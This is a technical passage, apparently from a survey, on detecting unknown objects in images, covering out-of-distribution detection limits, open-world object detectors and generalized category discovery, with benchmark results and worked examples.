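Detectors that use logit scores can make both kinds of error, rejecting known images and accepting unknown ones. An ImageNet photograph of several objects, all from known classes, lowers a classifier's confidence, and logit scores separated such photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which are unknown, scored about as familiar as known images. Across 14 networks, a logit-score threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unknown ones.

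Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- Outlier training teaches a network to be unsure about a collection of miscellaneous images. It improved the detection of most unknown classes in their tests, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images of known classes, such as noisy ones.
- An extra class for unknown objects, trained on cups and skyscrapers, let a network that knew keyboards and porcupines recognise bottles and cans as unknown, but the network had trouble with hamsters and mice.
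- Ensembles and related methods measure how much uncertainty about the right network remains after training. That uncertainty shrinks as the known classes get more training images, even though unknown objects are as likely to turn up as before.
- Larger networks helped, but slowly. With the largest DINOv2 model, the irreducible part of the error on a difficult ImageNet test was still above 5%, and the best available score remained well behind the oracle.

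Modelling the known images more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that weights all directions equally. Detection steadily improved, even though the model fitted the known images steadily worse.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) confirms this last effect and presents its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues. It traces one very bad result to a mistake in the benchmark, which included a class from the training data among the unknown classes. AUROC was 0.326 with that class and 0.911 without it. Such mistakes explain some apparent failures of detection, but not the confusion of cats and dogs, where the test was sound.

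The argument is strongest for classifiers trained only on a few known classes. DINOv3 was not trained to separate a short list of classes, so it can have features that distinguish dogs from cats even if the robot knows only cats. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes. Barkley and colleagues' results support this for common objects, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' results show that large errors remain for similar objects.

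### What known images alone can teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied mathematically when a detector is guaranteed to succeed. They considered a family of situations, each with its own known images, unknown images and share of unknown ones. Detection is learnable for a family if a single method, given enough known images, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error in every situation.

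If known and unknown images overlap, then under mild conditions no method can always learn the best rule for rejecting unknown images from known images alone. Suppose 10% of known images and 50% of unknown images fall in the same region of feature space. If a tenth of all images are unknown, accepting everything in the region as known causes errors on 5% of all images and rejecting it causes errors on 9%, so the system should accept. If half of all images are unknown, accepting causes 25% errors and rejecting only 5%, so it should reject. The training images include no unknown ones and look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which choice is better.

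Fang and colleagues proved that, even when the two groups do not overlap, many kinds of classifier cannot learn detection for every possible pair. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended this result to classifiers of any kind and disproved a conjecture from the earlier paper. Roughly, any finite set of spatula pictures leaves gaps in feature space, and the pictures do not determine whether a gap belongs to spatulas or hammers.

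The theorems concern guarantees over very broad families. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable under more favourable conditions, either when known and unknown images are always at least some fixed distance apart or when they do not overlap and the density of one group varies smoothly. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data often have such properties. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for AUROC and concluded that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

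### Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones

Overlap does the most harm when the classifier is also confident, because people tend to check doubtful cases and let confident ones pass. To measure this case, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, took only the unknown images to which the classifier gave a softmax probability of at least 0.9 and counted how many the whole system accepted.

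When the classes were aircraft models, replacing an older network, ResNet50, with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and classified correctly from 10% to 50%. It also raised the share of confidently misclassified unknown aircraft that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. The comparison is not exact because the two networks are confident about different images, but the more capable network clearly did not remove the danger of accepting unknown aircraft.

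Chen and colleagues' remedy is to check whether there is enough evidence that the image belongs to the predicted class. The image must lie close to training images of that class and clearly closer to them than to those of any other class. Most of its nearest neighbours must belong to the class, and the class mean must be nearer than any other. Only the weakest of these four results counts, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another. The method combines this with a measure of how much of the image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which known images mostly vary. An earlier method, ViM, also uses such a measure.

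The next table compares the methods at thresholds where all three reject the same share of known images.

| Data | Known images rejected | Confident unknowns accepted: softmax | ViM | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

The new method has the lowest figure on all three data sets, but its lead over ViM is small on two of them, and all three methods reject more than two-thirds of the known aircraft images. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot separate unknown images from a known class when their feature vectors fully overlap.

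Such errors can distort any work that relies on the results. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026), classifiers gave a probability above 0.9 to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of unknown images in three plankton collections. They mostly mistook each unknown group for one or a few known groups. A water sample full of bivalves, an unknown group that includes mussels, would seem to contain many gastropods, a known group that includes snails, and taking more samples would not average out the error.

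### How much of the flagged pile is new

Even when a detector has a high AUROC, most of the images it rejects as unknown can show known objects. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) gives a realistic example with 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarfs in the Polish city of Wrocław. Many of the statues look nearly alike. The system finds the stored photograph with the most similar DINOv3 feature vector and names the statue in it, and this name is correct 94.4% of the time. To test a photograph as if its statue were unknown, Kargın removed all other photographs of that statue from the collection.

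The system used the similarity to the best match as its familiarity score and reached an AUROC of 0.926. At the threshold where it accepted 90% of photographs of known statues, it also accepted 21.6% of photographs of unknown statues and flagged the other 78.4%. Suppose visitors send in 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show unknown statues. The system would flag 95 of the 950 photographs of known statues (10%) and about 39 of the 50 photographs of unknown ones (78.4%). Only 29% of the 134 flagged photographs would show unknown statues, and the system would miss another 11 that do.

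If u is the share of unknown images, d the share of them that the system flags and f the share of known images that it flags, the new share of the pile is

u × d / (u × d + (1 − u) × f)

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on u:

| Unknown among 1,000 photographs | Known ones flagged | Unknown ones flagged | Share of the pile that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 8 | 7% |
| 50 | 95 | 39 | 29% |
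| 200 | 80 | 157 | 66% |
| 500 | 50 | 392 | 89% |

AUROC does not depend on u, so it does not reflect this problem. Kargın also tried scoring photographs by the difference in similarity between the best and second-best matching statues. This raised AUROC to 0.959 and cut the share of unknown photographs accepted as known to 7.7%. In the example with 50 unknown photographs, the system would then flag 46 of them, but it would still flag the 95 known ones, so the unknown share of flagged photographs would rise only to 33%. Reducing those false alarms requires a more lenient threshold, which also accepts more photographs of unknown statues.

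Some methods account for the expected share of unknown inputs. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) uses this share to calculate the probability that an input is unknown, then estimates how likely each acceptance or rejection is to be wrong. A person can then check the most doubtful decisions first. Someone still has to estimate the share, which is hard when there is little to base an estimate on, as with a robot in a new house.

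## Finding unknown objects inside a scene

So far, each picture has shown one object for the system to classify. A robot looking at a kitchen counter may see a mug, two plates and a hammer. It needs an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and gives every box a class and a confidence score. An open-world detector should also draw a box around the hammer, which it hasn't learned to recognize, and label it "unknown". Like a classifier, it can mistake the hammer for a spatula, but it can also fail to detect the hammer.

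Ordinary training encourages detectors to miss unknown objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem of open-world detection and explained why this happens. Annotators draw boxes only around objects from a fixed list of classes. If hammers are not on the list, a hammer in a training image has no box, and any box the detector draws there counts as a mistake. The detector therefore learns to treat hammers as background. Even so, earlier tests had found that detectors often assign unknown objects to known classes, sometimes with very high confidence. An open-world detector must therefore separate unknown objects from both the background and similar known objects.

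### The benchmark and its measures

Most experiments use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around objects from 80 classes. Joseph and colleagues divided these classes into four tasks of 20. Task 1 has the classes from PASCAL VOC, an older collection, including people, cars, cats and bottles. Task 2 adds classes such as trucks, elephants and toasters, Task 3 adds sports equipment and food, and Task 4 adds household objects such as cups, forks and laptops. The training images for each task have boxes only for that task's 20 classes. After Task 1 the other 60 classes count as unknown, and after Task 4 none do.

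Researchers now call this split M-OWODB. A later split, S-OWODB, keeps related classes together, so the detector learns all the animals and vehicles in Task 1.

A detector's box matches an object if its intersection over union with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes match if one is shifted 3 units to the side of the other (70/130, or 0.54), but not if it is shifted 4 units (60/140, or 0.43).

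Four measures are common:

- Mean average precision (mAP) applies to known classes. For each class, the evaluator goes through the detections from most to least confident and notes the precision (the share that are correct) as recall (the share of objects found) increases. Average precision is the average over these levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.
- Unknown recall is the share of annotated unknown objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown".
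- Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce precision on known classes. It is the precision without unknown objects divided by the precision with them, minus 1, at a fixed recall of 0.8.
- Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that the detector assigns to known classes.

Suppose 80 of a detector's 100 boxes for known classes are correct, a precision of 0.8. If the detector also places 25 known-class boxes on unknown objects in the test images, precision falls to 80/125, or 0.64, and the wilderness impact is 0.8/0.64 − 1 = 0.25. A detector that overlooked every unknown object would score a perfect 0 on both this measure and absolute open-set error, so neither can replace unknown recall.

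### How ORE works

ORE, a detector by Joseph and colleagues, extends Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector. The first stage proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. The second stage classifies the boxes and adjusts their edges.

ORE first selects the proposals with the highest objectness among those that do not overlap any annotated object, and gives them the pseudo-label "unknown". If a training photograph has an annotated bottle and an unannotated hammer, a proposal around the hammer may be labeled unknown instead of background. ORE may also mislabel background, such as a shadow, as an unknown object.

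Next, ORE trains the network to separate the classes in feature space, with all pseudo-labelled unknowns as one additional class. For an object of class c with feature vector f, the loss to minimise is

D(f, p_c) + the sum over other classes i of max(0, Δ − D(f, pᵢ))

where D is a distance, pᵢ is the mean of class i and Δ is a margin. Suppose Δ is 4 and the hammer lies 1 unit from the mean of the unknowns, 3 from the mean for bottles and 6 from the mean for chairs. The loss is 1 + (4 − 3) + 0 = 2. Training reduces it by moving the hammer closer to the other unknowns and farther from the bottles, while the chairs are already far enough away. As the network changes, ORE regularly recalculates the class means from recent feature vectors and moves the old means part of the way towards the new ones.

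Finally, ORE computes the energy of each detection, which is defined with a minus sign so that unknown objects tend to score high. It fits one Weibull curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects in a separate validation set. If a detection's energy is more probable under the second curve, ORE labels the object "unknown". People can then label the objects of interest, and ORE learns them as new classes.

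The table gives the results after Task 1. The last row shows the results for a detector that Joseph and colleagues trained with correct labels for both the known and unknown classes.

| System | Wilderness impact | Absolute open-set error | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.070 | 13,396 | 56.2% |
| ORE without the energy step | 0.056 | 12,064 | 56.4% |
| ORE | 0.022 | 8,234 | 56.3% |
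| Trained with labels for unknown classes | 0.020 | 7,080 | 57.8% |

ORE seems to come close to the detector with all the labels, but most of its improvement depends on the energy step.

### The validation set with unknown labels

ORE needs a validation set with annotated unknown objects to fit the second Weibull curve. In *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (2022), Zhao, Qiao and colleagues objected that this produces misleading gains and breaks the task's rule that only known classes have labels before testing. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also continued to train its network on the validation set. Without this extra training, ORE's mAP on known classes fell from 58.45% to 53.96%, and it labelled many known objects "unknown". Later comparisons, such as *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023), therefore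 leave out the energy step.

Zhao and colleagues also split unknown recall into two factors: the share of unknown objects that the detector locates, whatever label it gives them, and the share of those located objects that it labels "unknown". On a new benchmark with fuller annotations, ORE without the energy step located 20.7% of unknown objects after Task 1 and labelled 16.7% of those correctly, for an unknown recall of 3.5%. The energy step, which uses the forbidden labels, raised the share labelled correctly to 38.0% and recall to 7.8%, but the share located stayed about the same, at 20.4%.

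The pseudo-labels also did little to help locate objects, since plain Faster R-CNN already located 20.5% without them. A detector trained with all the labels located 71.0%. Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the pseudo-labels by keeping only proposals that closely matched regions from Selective Search, an older algorithm that groups areas of similar colour and texture. This filter and a stricter rule for accepting known classes together raised unknown recall to 9.1%, far below the 68.8% of the detector trained with all the labels.

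### Better ways to choose unknown examples

OW-DETR replaced Faster R-CNN with a transformer that produces a fixed number of candidate boxes. To find unknowns, OW-DETR averages the strength of the network's responses inside each box that matches no annotated object, then pseudo-labels the five strongest candidates as unknown (described in *PROB*, Zohar, Wang and Yeung, 2022). This assumes that the network responds more strongly to an object than to an empty wall, but it may also respond strongly to part of a known object, such as a wheel.

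Zohar and colleagues' own detector, PROB, estimates objectness without pseudo-labels. It fits a single Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of annotated objects of all classes, and uses closeness to this distribution as a sign that an object is present. The methods in the previous sections instead used distance from known classes as a sign that an object is unknown. In PROB, a separate part of the network chooses the class.

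A network that learns where to look from annotated objects mostly proposes regions that might contain known classes. To counter this bias, RandBox trains on boxes at random positions. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) reports that RandBox found 10.6% of unknown objects after Task 1, compared with 19.4% for PROB. But RandBox assigned fewer unknown objects to known classes (4,498, compared with 5,195 for PROB).

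Two more recent systems build on OrthogonalDet, a 2024 detector that estimates objectness from the length of a feature vector and the class from its direction. Majee and colleagues' CROWD, one of the two, chooses its pseudo-labelled unknowns as a group. It starts with about 500 proposals per image, discards those with an objectness below 0.2 and sets aside those that match annotated objects. It treats the 30% of the remainder that differ most from known objects as background. From the rest it selects ten proposals, U, with the largest gain over the known objects K and the background B:

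gain = f(U ∪ K ∪ B) − f(K ∪ B)

The function f measures how much information a set of proposals contains. It has diminishing returns, meaning that the same proposal adds less to a larger set. A second box around the same hammer therefore adds little, and so does a box that resembles a known bottle.

The background rule may treat an unknown object that looks nothing like the known ones as background. When Majee and colleagues increased the background share from 30% to 50%, unknown recall after Task 1 fell from 57.9% to 55.4%. They also added a training loss that keeps known classes compact and separate from the unknowns, but the selection method accounts for nearly all the improvement in unknown recall. One version of it raised OrthogonalDet's recall from 24.6% to 56.4% without the new loss, while the loss alone gave at most 25.0%.

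The other system, DEUS, changes how the detector represents unknowns. Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, argue that earlier detectors treat unknown objects merely as things outside the known classes, and therefore confuse them with background. DEUS sets up 128 fixed directions in feature space with equal angles between them, and reserves half for known objects and half for unknown ones. For each half, it multiplies the feature vector by each of the 64 directions and combines the results into an energy score. If s_u is the score for the unknown half and s_k the score for the known half, the loss for a pseudo-labelled unknown includes

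max(0, m − (s_u − s_k))²

With a margin m of 1, a hammer with s_u = 2.5 and s_k = 2 has a loss of 0.25, so training continues to push it towards the unknown half. Training pushes annotated objects towards the known half and discourages high scores for background in either half. In Heo and colleagues' tests, this separation raised unknown recall after Task 1 from 36.8% to 65.1%, with almost no change in mAP on known classes.

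Pseudo-labels can also come from another network. *Open-set object detection* (2024) reports a test in which ORE found 7.5% of unknown objects with its own pseudo-labels and 50.2% with labels from MAVL, a pretrained detector. The results depend heavily on the quality of the labels, but MAVL was trained on images with text, which may have included many of the supposedly unknown classes. That would be leakage.

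### Unknown objects that the detector discards

A detector may also locate an unknown object and then drop it from its final output. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to each of the 15,704 annotated unknown objects in the Task 1 test images, using RandBox without its pseudo-labels. When the network could assign only known classes, its candidate boxes covered 67.3% of the unknown objects, and it gave all of these a known label. It labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases.

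They then added an output called "not known" for everything outside the known classes, including background. The network now labelled most of the covered objects correctly, but only 0.5% of all unknown objects appeared in the final results, because the detector keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image and nearly all of these were background. Unknown objects often resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, so the network gave them a lower "not known" probability than background (a median of 0.69, compared with 0.84). Reversing the order, so that boxes with a low "not known" probability came first, raised unknown recall to 37.6%.

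Zhang and colleagues' detector, NEST, replaces this ranking with one based on how well a box is predicted to fit an object. A box that cuts off half a bottle should score low and a box that fits it closely should score high, and what the network learns from bottles carries over to hammers. The ranker trains only on boxes whose intersection over union with an annotated object exceeds 0.3. Without this threshold, a perfect box around an unannotated hammer would count as a bad fit, and the network would again learn to treat the hammer as background. With the new ranking, unknown recall reached 43.5%, while mAP on known classes was 62.4%, about one point below that of the network without the "not known" output.

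Zhang and colleagues also avoided ORE's mistake with validation data when they chose NEST's settings. They removed the labels of five of the 20 known classes from the training images and treated those classes as unknown.

### Comparing unknown recall

The table shows unknown recall on M-OWODB and the absolute open-set error after Task 1. ORE's figures are without the energy step.

| System | Year | Unknown recall, Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Absolute open-set error, Task 1 |
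|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 2021 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 10,459 |
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 10,240 |
| PROB | 2022 | 19.4% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 5,195 |
| RandBox | 2023 | 10.6% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4,498 |
| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 4,148 |
| CROWD | 2025 | 57.9% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 3,823 |
| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 4,376 |
| DEUS | 2026 | 65.1% | 66.2% | 69.0% | not given |

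CROWD and DEUS have the highest unknown recall, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they appear to be allowed more boxes per image. Most systems keep at most 100, while CROWD's public code allows up to 10,000 and the description of DEUS suggests a similar rule. Zhang and colleagues left both out of their comparison for this reason. Extra boxes can raise unknown recall because the metric does not penalise unnecessary ones. A detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown". Both systems also improved greatly on their own baselines, so the extra boxes may not explain the whole gain. But a higher limit helps a detector more if it labels more boxes "unknown".

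Duplicate annotations in M-OWODB, reported in *O1O* (Yavuz and Güney, 2024), also complicate DEUS's figures. When Heo and colleagues corrected them and reran OrthogonalDet, its unknown recall after Task 1 was 36.3% instead of 24.6%.

Even among systems that keep 100 boxes, recall depends on how many they label "unknown". Zhang and colleagues tested this on a random division of the COCO classes. After Task 1, NEST found 42.5% of unknown objects and OrthogonalDet found 14.4%. When NEST could keep only as many unknown boxes as OrthogonalDet, about 12 per image, its recall fell to 20.7%. Most of its lead in this task therefore came from labelling more boxes "unknown", although it still found more unknown objects with the same number of boxes.

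How high recall could go is also unclear. *REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer detector with correct labels for unknown objects and called the result an upper limit. That detector found only 32.9% of unknown objects after Task 1, less than NEST finds without such labels, so the figure is a limit of one detector and training method rather than of the task.

### Why precision on unknown objects is hard to measure

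Precision, the share of "unknown" boxes that contain real unknown objects, would show whether a detector was just producing more boxes. But to measure it, evaluators would need labels for every object in the test images. COCO has no class for hammers, for example, so a detector that correctly boxes a hammer as "unknown" gets no credit, and precision would count the box as an error.

Precision on unknown objects is especially hard to measure on M-OWODB. Nearly half of its roughly 10,200 test images come from PASCAL VOC, which has boxes only for the 20 classes of Task 1. Zhao and colleagues point out that correct detections of other objects in these images would count as false. The remaining images have about three annotated unknown objects each after Task 1. If a detector labelled 30 boxes "unknown" in each of those remaining images, its measured precision on them would be at most about 10%,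 even if all 30 contained different real objects.

More annotation would help, but annotators would also have to agree on what counts as an object. A mug is an object, but its handle, a label on it or a stain on the counter might be too. For this reason, *Open-set object detection* reports no precision for unknowns on VOC and COCO images, but it does report average precision on a road-scene benchmark that defines which unknown objects count.

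*Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) calls wilderness impact and absolute open-set error inappropriate measures, and it also restricts the task. In one of its tests, all the known and unknown classes are animals, so evaluators can annotate every animal and calculate average precision for the unknown ones. The result does not show how a detector would handle objects that aren't animals, such as a hammer.

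## Grouping unknown images into new classes without labels

A robot that flags unknown objects might collect a mix of pictures showing hammers, corkscrews and a few mugs that it wrongly flagged as unknown. To learn new classes from these pictures without a person's help, it must first work out which ones show the same kind of object. Category discovery methods do this using labelled images of the known classes.

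### How known classes help

Bird photographs can sensibly be grouped by species, pose or background, and a clustering algorithm may not choose the intended grouping if nothing indicates which to use. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) shows this with feature vectors from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. An ordinary clustering algorithm used them to group bird photographs, and the groups roughly followed pose or background instead of species.

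Labels for some of the species supply the missing information. If photographs with the same label show birds in different poses and places, training makes the features depend less on pose and background and more on traits such as bill shape and plumage. Unlabelled species also differ in these traits, so the improved features help to separate them too. With cars, He and colleagues report that parts of the network specialised in windscreens, headlights or wheel arches after such training, and new car models have these too.

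The effect is large on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (Wen, Zhao and Qi, 2022) reports that clustering with unmodified DINO features grouped 32.1% of the images from new classes correctly. A method that trained the features further, using labels for half of the species, reached 48.7%. This method also trained on the unlabelled images, so the labels do not account for all of the gain.

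Known classes help less when the features that separate them from the new classes are different from those that separate the new classes from each other. For example, Wen and colleagues ask how ImageNet's labelled classes, which range from dogs to trucks, could help a system tell bird species apart.

### Novel and generalized category discovery

In novel category discovery, introduced in 2019, every unlabelled image belongs to a new class, so the system only has to divide the images among the new classes. In generalized category discovery, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022, the unlabelled images come from both known and new classes, so the system has to recognise the images from known classes and group the rest.

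The generalized version is closer to what a robot would face, since even a good detector flags many known objects as unknown. It is also harder. In He and colleagues' survey, the UNO method correctly grouped 59.2% of the images on CUB when all the unlabelled birds belonged to new species. When known species were mixed in, an extended version of UNO correctly grouped 28.1% of the images of new species. The two tests use different scoring, so the comparison is approximate.

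In the usual CUB test for generalized discovery, 100 species are known and 100 are new. The system gets labels for half of the photographs of known species, about 1,500. The unlabelled set contains the other 1,500 and about 3,000 photographs of new species, so two-thirds of it shows new species. A robot's collection may contain a much smaller share of new classes. In the bronze dwarfs example, 29% of the flagged photographs showed unknown statues.

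### Contrastive features and semi-supervised k-means

Vaze and colleagues' 2022 method improves the features before clustering them. It starts from a DINO network and trains only the last block of layers, using contrastive learning, which moves some pairs of feature vectors together and others apart.

For each image, the system makes two randomly altered versions, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. If z and z′ are the feature vectors of the two versions, scaled to length 1, the loss is

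−log( exp(z · z′ / τ) / Σ exp(z · zⱼ′ / τ) )

where the sum runs over the other images in the same training batch. The product z · z′ is 1 if the two vectors are identical and smaller if they point in different directions. The temperature τ is a constant, and a low value makes the most similar images dominate the sum.

Suppose τ is 1, the two versions of a sparrow photograph have a similarity of 0.8, and the batch contains two other images with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is −log(2.23 / (1.82 + 1.22)), or 0.31. If training raises the similarity between the two sparrow versions to 0.9 and lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.04.

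This part of the training needs no labels, but it treats every other image as different, so it also pushes apart two photographs of the same species. A second loss, applied to labelled images, partly corrects this. It matches each image with all the others that share its label, instead of with an altered version of itself, so training pulls the whole class together. The total loss is 0.65 times the first loss plus 0.35 times the second.

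The clustering step uses semi-supervised k-means. Ordinary k-means places a chosen number of centres among the feature vectors, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The semi-supervised version also keeps labelled images in the cluster of their own class throughout.

In a simple example, each bird image is described by one number. The labelled sparrows are at 1 and 2, the labelled gulls are at 7, 10 and 10, and four unlabelled birds are at 1.5, 5, 6 and 9. The centres for the sparrows and gulls start at 1.5 and 9, and a third centre, for a new class, starts at 5. The birds at 5 and 6 are nearest to the third centre, so that centre moves to 5.5. The labelled gull at 7 is now closer to the new centre than to the gulls' centre. Ordinary k-means would move it to the new class,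 but this algorithm keeps labelled images in their known classes. It stops with one unlabelled bird grouped with the sparrows, one with the gulls and two in the new class.

*NovelCraft* (2022) points out that k-means places each image in exactly one cluster and assumes that all clusters are about equally common. K-means can also be slow, taking nine minutes in Wen and colleagues' tests to assign the unlabelled bird images to clusters and two and a half hours for a larger collection of plant images.

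### SimGCD and the pull towards known classes

SimGCD, proposed by Wen and colleagues, replaces the clustering step with a trained classifier. It keeps the two contrastive losses and adds a prototype for every class, known or new. Each prototype is a vector that starts at random and is adjusted during training. To compute class probabilities, the classifier divides the similarity between the image's feature vector and each prototype by a temperature of 0.1, then applies a softmax.

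Labelled images train the classifier in the usual way. For an unlabelled image, the system again makes two altered versions and uses its prediction for one as a pseudo-label for the other. It computes the pseudo-label at a lower temperature, which puts more of the probability on the most similar prototype. If the similarities to three prototypes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities at the normal temperature are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At a temperature of 0.04, the first rises to 0.92, so training pushes the image further towards the first prototype. Early in training, when predictions are least reliable, SimGCD uses a temperature closer to 0.07, which raises the first probability only to 0.81.

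If an image's first prototype is wrong, this procedure reinforces the mistake. Such mistakes tend to favour the known classes, because their prototypes are trained on correct labels from the start, while those of the new classes have only pseudo-labels. A hammer that looks a little like a spatula may therefore get "spatula" as its pseudo-label, and the network then represents it as more like a spatula after every round. Wen and colleagues found many errors of this kind in earlier classifiers. The extended version of UNO scored 28.1% on new bird species, which was worse than plain k-means on unmodified features.

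To keep the model from assigning every image to known classes, SimGCD averages the predicted probabilities over a batch and subtracts a multiple of the average's entropy from the loss. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is highest when all classes are equally common. With two known and two new classes, an average of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.69, while (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has 1.39. If some classes are much rarer than others, however, this term wrongly pushes the predictions towards equal class sizes.

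With DINO features, SimGCD raised accuracy on new classes from 48.7% to 57.7% for birds and from 29.9% to 45.0% for cars. It also assigned the unlabelled bird images to classes in 18 seconds. But the conflict between known and new classes remained, as accuracy on known classes peaked early in training and then slowly declined while accuracy on new classes improved.

### Measuring accuracy when groups have no names

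A cluster number such as 21 is neither right nor wrong by itself, so evaluators first match the clusters to the true classes. Clustering accuracy is the share of images that are correct under the best possible matching:

accuracy = max over p of (1/M) × (number of images with yᵢ = p(ŷᵢ))

M is the number of unlabelled images, yᵢ is the true class of image i, ŷᵢ is its cluster, and p assigns each cluster to a different class. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best p without trying every possibility. Evaluators then use this one matching to calculate accuracy for all images, for known classes and for new classes. *Hierarchical Generalized Category Discovery for Brain Tumor Classification in Digital Pathology* (2025) applies the same procedure to tumour images.

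Suppose a robot sorts ten pictures into three groups. Spatulas are known, and the other two classes are new.

| | Spatulas | Hammers | Corkscrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The best matching treats group 1 as hammers, group 2 as spatulas and group 3 as corkscrews. Under this matching, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 10 pictures are correct, an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, on the known class and 5/7, or 71%, on the new classes.

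This is fair if the groups come from a clustering algorithm that numbers them arbitrarily. But if they come from a classifier like SimGCD, group 1 might be its output for "spatula". The robot would have called three hammers spatulas, and the matching would count all three as correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore propose, in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, matching only the outputs for new classes and leaving those for known classes as they are. In the example, this leaves only one spatula and two pictures of new classes correct. Overall accuracy falls to 30%, and accuracy on new classes to 29%.

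Wang and colleagues rescored seven combinations of methods and features. The scores did not change on common objects from CIFAR-10 and changed by less than two points on birds. But on Herbarium 19, a collection of pressed plants from 683 species, the usual scoring had overstated accuracy on new classes by 17 to 26 points. Accuracy fell most for SimGCD with features from the vision-language model CLIP, from 38.3% to 12.6%. One method also moved from sixth place to first in the ranking.

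They also tried to reduce the underlying errors with two additional losses. One pushes the total probability of all known classes towards their estimated share of the unlabelled images, and the other pushes the prototypes of new classes apart. In the worst case above, this raised accuracy on new plants to 43.6% under the stricter scoring, but lowered accuracy on known plants from 77.3% to 57.9%. To estimate the share, they used the fact that half of the images from known classes had labels. When the system had to estimate this fraction too, accuracy on new plants was 32.7%.

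### Better features and better methods

He et al. collected results for dozens of methods. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on new bird species, using the usual scoring.

| Method | Year | DINO features | DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues' method | 2022 | 48.7% | 72.3% |
| SimGCD | 2022 | 57.7% | 68.3% |
| SelEx | 2024 | 72.8% | 88.5% |
| HypCD | 2025 | 81.8% | 93.4% |

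SelEx sorts images into a hierarchy of coarse and fine clusters and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels. *Hyperbolic Category Discovery* (Liu, He and Han, 2025) describes HypCD, which changes the geometry of the feature space and can be added to SelEx, SimGCD or the 2022 method.

Liu and colleagues argue that images have a tree-like structure, in which a bird has a head and the head has a bill, and that ordinary space represents trees poorly. The number of branches can double at each level, but the area of a flat disc grows only with the square of its radius, so the outer branches become crowded. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with the radius, which leaves more room for them. Their method, HypCD, limits the length of each feature vector and maps it into a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which the same difference in coordinates corresponds to a larger distance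 near the edge. In a ball of radius 1, the points 0 and 0.1 on a line through the centre are 0.20 apart, while the points 0.89 and 0.99 are 2.45 apart. Contrastive training then compares images by both distance and angle in this space.

Accuracy rose by 44.7 points from the lowest figure in the table to the highest. Switching the 2022 method from DINO to DINOv2 features adds 23.6 points, while replacing it with HypCD and keeping DINO features adds 33.1. The two gains overlap, since HypCD is only 21.1 points better than the 2022 method when both use DINOv2. Better features can also reverse a ranking. For example, SimGCD was ahead of the 2022 method with DINO but behind it with DINOv2.

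Leakage from DINOv2's training data may also account for some of the gain from features. Most methods train on the same unlabelled images they are scored on, so the figures do not measure how well a system would recognise a bird in a new image.

Results are also better on birds than on some other collections. With DINOv2 features, HypCD reached 84.1% on new aircraft models and 79.2% on new cars. With DINO features, it reached 36.9% on Herbarium 19, just above SimGCD's 36.4%.

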